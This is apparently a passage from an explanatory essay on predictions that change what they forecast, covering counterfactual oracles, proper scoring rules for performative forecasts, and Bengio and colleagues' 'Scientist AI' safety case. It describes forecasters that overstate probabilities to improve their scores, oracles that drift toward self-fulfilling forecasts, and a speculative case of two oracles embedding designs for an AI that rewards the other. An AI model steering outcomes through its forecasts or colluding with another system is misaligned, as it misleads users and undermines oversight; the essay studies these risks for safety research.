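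For some purposes, it is useful to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that turn out wrong because people act on them. A city, for example, needs to know how bad a flood would be if nobody prepared for it. But a supplier deciding how much to produce needs to know what will happen after the forecast is announced, so it would have to work out the forecast's effect separately.

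But the flood forecast is also the kind that does the most harm when hidden. If each warning would prevent $500 million of damage, hiding one in a hundred costs an average of $5 million per warning. Operators can't avoid this by hiding only unimportant answers, because the oracle would then learn nothing about floods. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the hidden cases occur only in the system's planning model. Operators can then read every real warning, but the forecasts are only as good as that model.

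Operators who lose an important answer will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle's target would then depend on how people react to the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably ask again anyway, perhaps by rephrasing the question.

The same problem arises when two laboratories run separate counterfactual oracles. Suppose the market responds to either laboratory's forecast according to the profit formula above. When the first laboratory hides its forecast, the second laboratory's is still public. If the second oracle publishes 6, the profit in the first oracle's hidden cases is 7.8, so the first learns to forecast 7.8. The second then learns to forecast 8.88, and the two gradually approach the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5, even though neither gains by influencing its own target. The laboratories could prevent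 this by hiding their forecasts on the same occasions, if they knew about each other and agreed to cooperate.

Armstrong describes a more speculative link in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Two oracles might each include in their answers a design for an AI that would later give the other the maximum reward. An oracle would do this only if it treated the other's choice as tied to its own, even though neither choice causes the other. Armstrong adds that this depends on how the oracles make decisions and on the precautions people take. A causal diagram of a single oracle would not show the danger. One commenter proposes that each oracle forecast a world in which every copy of its own algorithm gives a blank answer, but concedes that "copy" may be hard to define.

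### Scoring forecasts that people read

Nobody would need to hide forecasts if a scoring rule made honesty the best policy for published ones too. The classical theory doesn't provide such a rule. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

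Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analysed forecasting without that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public, and they treat this as the standard of honesty. In the demand example, 100 and 160 are both fixed points. A forecaster that maximises its score may not report a fixed point.

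Suppose the chance that a product succeeds is 0.3 plus half of the published forecast. Only a forecast of 60% matches the chance it produces, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its expected squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and has an expected squared error of 0.20. A forecaster scored on squared error therefore does best by forecasting 100%, which overstates the chance by 20 percentage points, even though an honest forecast exists.

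Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true belief gets the best score when forecasts don't affect outcomes) fails in some case like this. They also prove that such failures are typical. If the relationship between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relationships, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point with every outcome still possible.

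When a forecast of two possible outcomes is scored by squared error, the gap between the forecast and the real probability is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times its distance from 50%. In the product example, this limit is 0.5 × 50 = 25 percentage points, and the actual gap is 20. The gap is therefore small when the forecast has little influence. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear relationships, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common.

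With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. But every such rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every relationship within the limit. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a narrower model of two-outcome forecasts, which includes audits, and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in that model.

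Even a rule that guarantees honesty can leave the forecaster a choice between honest forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the forecast, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. An AI that minimises this error therefore has a reason to choose a forecast closer to certainty, but no reason to choose the one that makes a run unlikely.

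Alternatively, developers can change how the system learns rather than how it is scored. They can repeatedly fit the forecast to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, without giving the system credit for changing them. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a fixed point, which corresponds to a stable model in the theory of performative prediction. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% drifts down to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% drifts up to 90%, so what happens to the bank depends on the first forecast. The result can be just as bad for the bank's customers, even though the system has no incentive to steer it.

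### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building powerful AI that predicts but does not pursue goals. This "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain its data and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. People could use it for research or to check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents.

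They argue that such a predictor would have no incentive to steer the world, for several reasons. It would train on a fixed set of data, so the effects of its forecasts could not improve its training score. Each question would have one correct answer, the probability that follows from the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the system would have no room to choose an answer based on the answer's effects. It would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask what would happen if the system's output had no influence, as with the counterfactual oracle, but without having to hide real answers.

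Bengio and colleagues concede that several self-fulfilling forecasts could each be correct, which would let even a pure predictor choose between them. Asking what would happen without the forecast avoids this, but if that hypothetical contradicts the data, it has a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined and no answer would be incorrect. They suggest rejecting such questions and using a second copy of the system to check whether releasing an answer would do harm.

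Rubi and Johannes point out that the historical data used to train an oracle contain no cases in which its own forecast affected the outcome. A system that ignores its influence on outcomes and one that would use it therefore fit the data equally well, and developers don't yet know how to make training produce the first kind.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal safety case, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the predictor must estimate. They no longer rely on asking about a world without the forecast. They also suggest including small artificial examples of self-fulfilling forecasts in the training data. For the demand question, the predictor would estimate demand after an announcement of 100, of 160, and so on. Separate, ordinary code would look for an announcement that matches the demand predicted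 to follow it. If several match, the code would choose between them by written rules that people can inspect.

This gives users a forecast of the world they will actually live in, which the counterfactual oracle can't do. Someone still has to choose between 100 and 160, but that choice is now visible. Under this design, developers also can't choose between versions of the predictor based on how accurate their published forecasts were, because that would be an outer loop that rewards influence. They may add later outcomes to the data only for a new training run.

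The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized predictors with the same training error, taken at the error level where that share is largest. The second is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards those errors for their effects. They don't measure either number on a trained system.

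They also give a mathematical definition of indifference to consequences and test it on a toy example. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast that puts the probability of an upward move between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor that meets the definition can't steer the number toward +10 from both sides, because it must treat +10 and −10 alike. But it could still hold the number near zero, where the two directions mirror each other, so the definition doesn't rule out every way of making the world easier to predict.

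*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component that needs independent checks and operational controls around it. Wiblin, introducing an interview recorded with Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice and think it may come too late to matter because other AI systems' capabilities are advancing so fast. The safety case covers a single predictor and does not establish whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact, as the two laboratories' oracles did.
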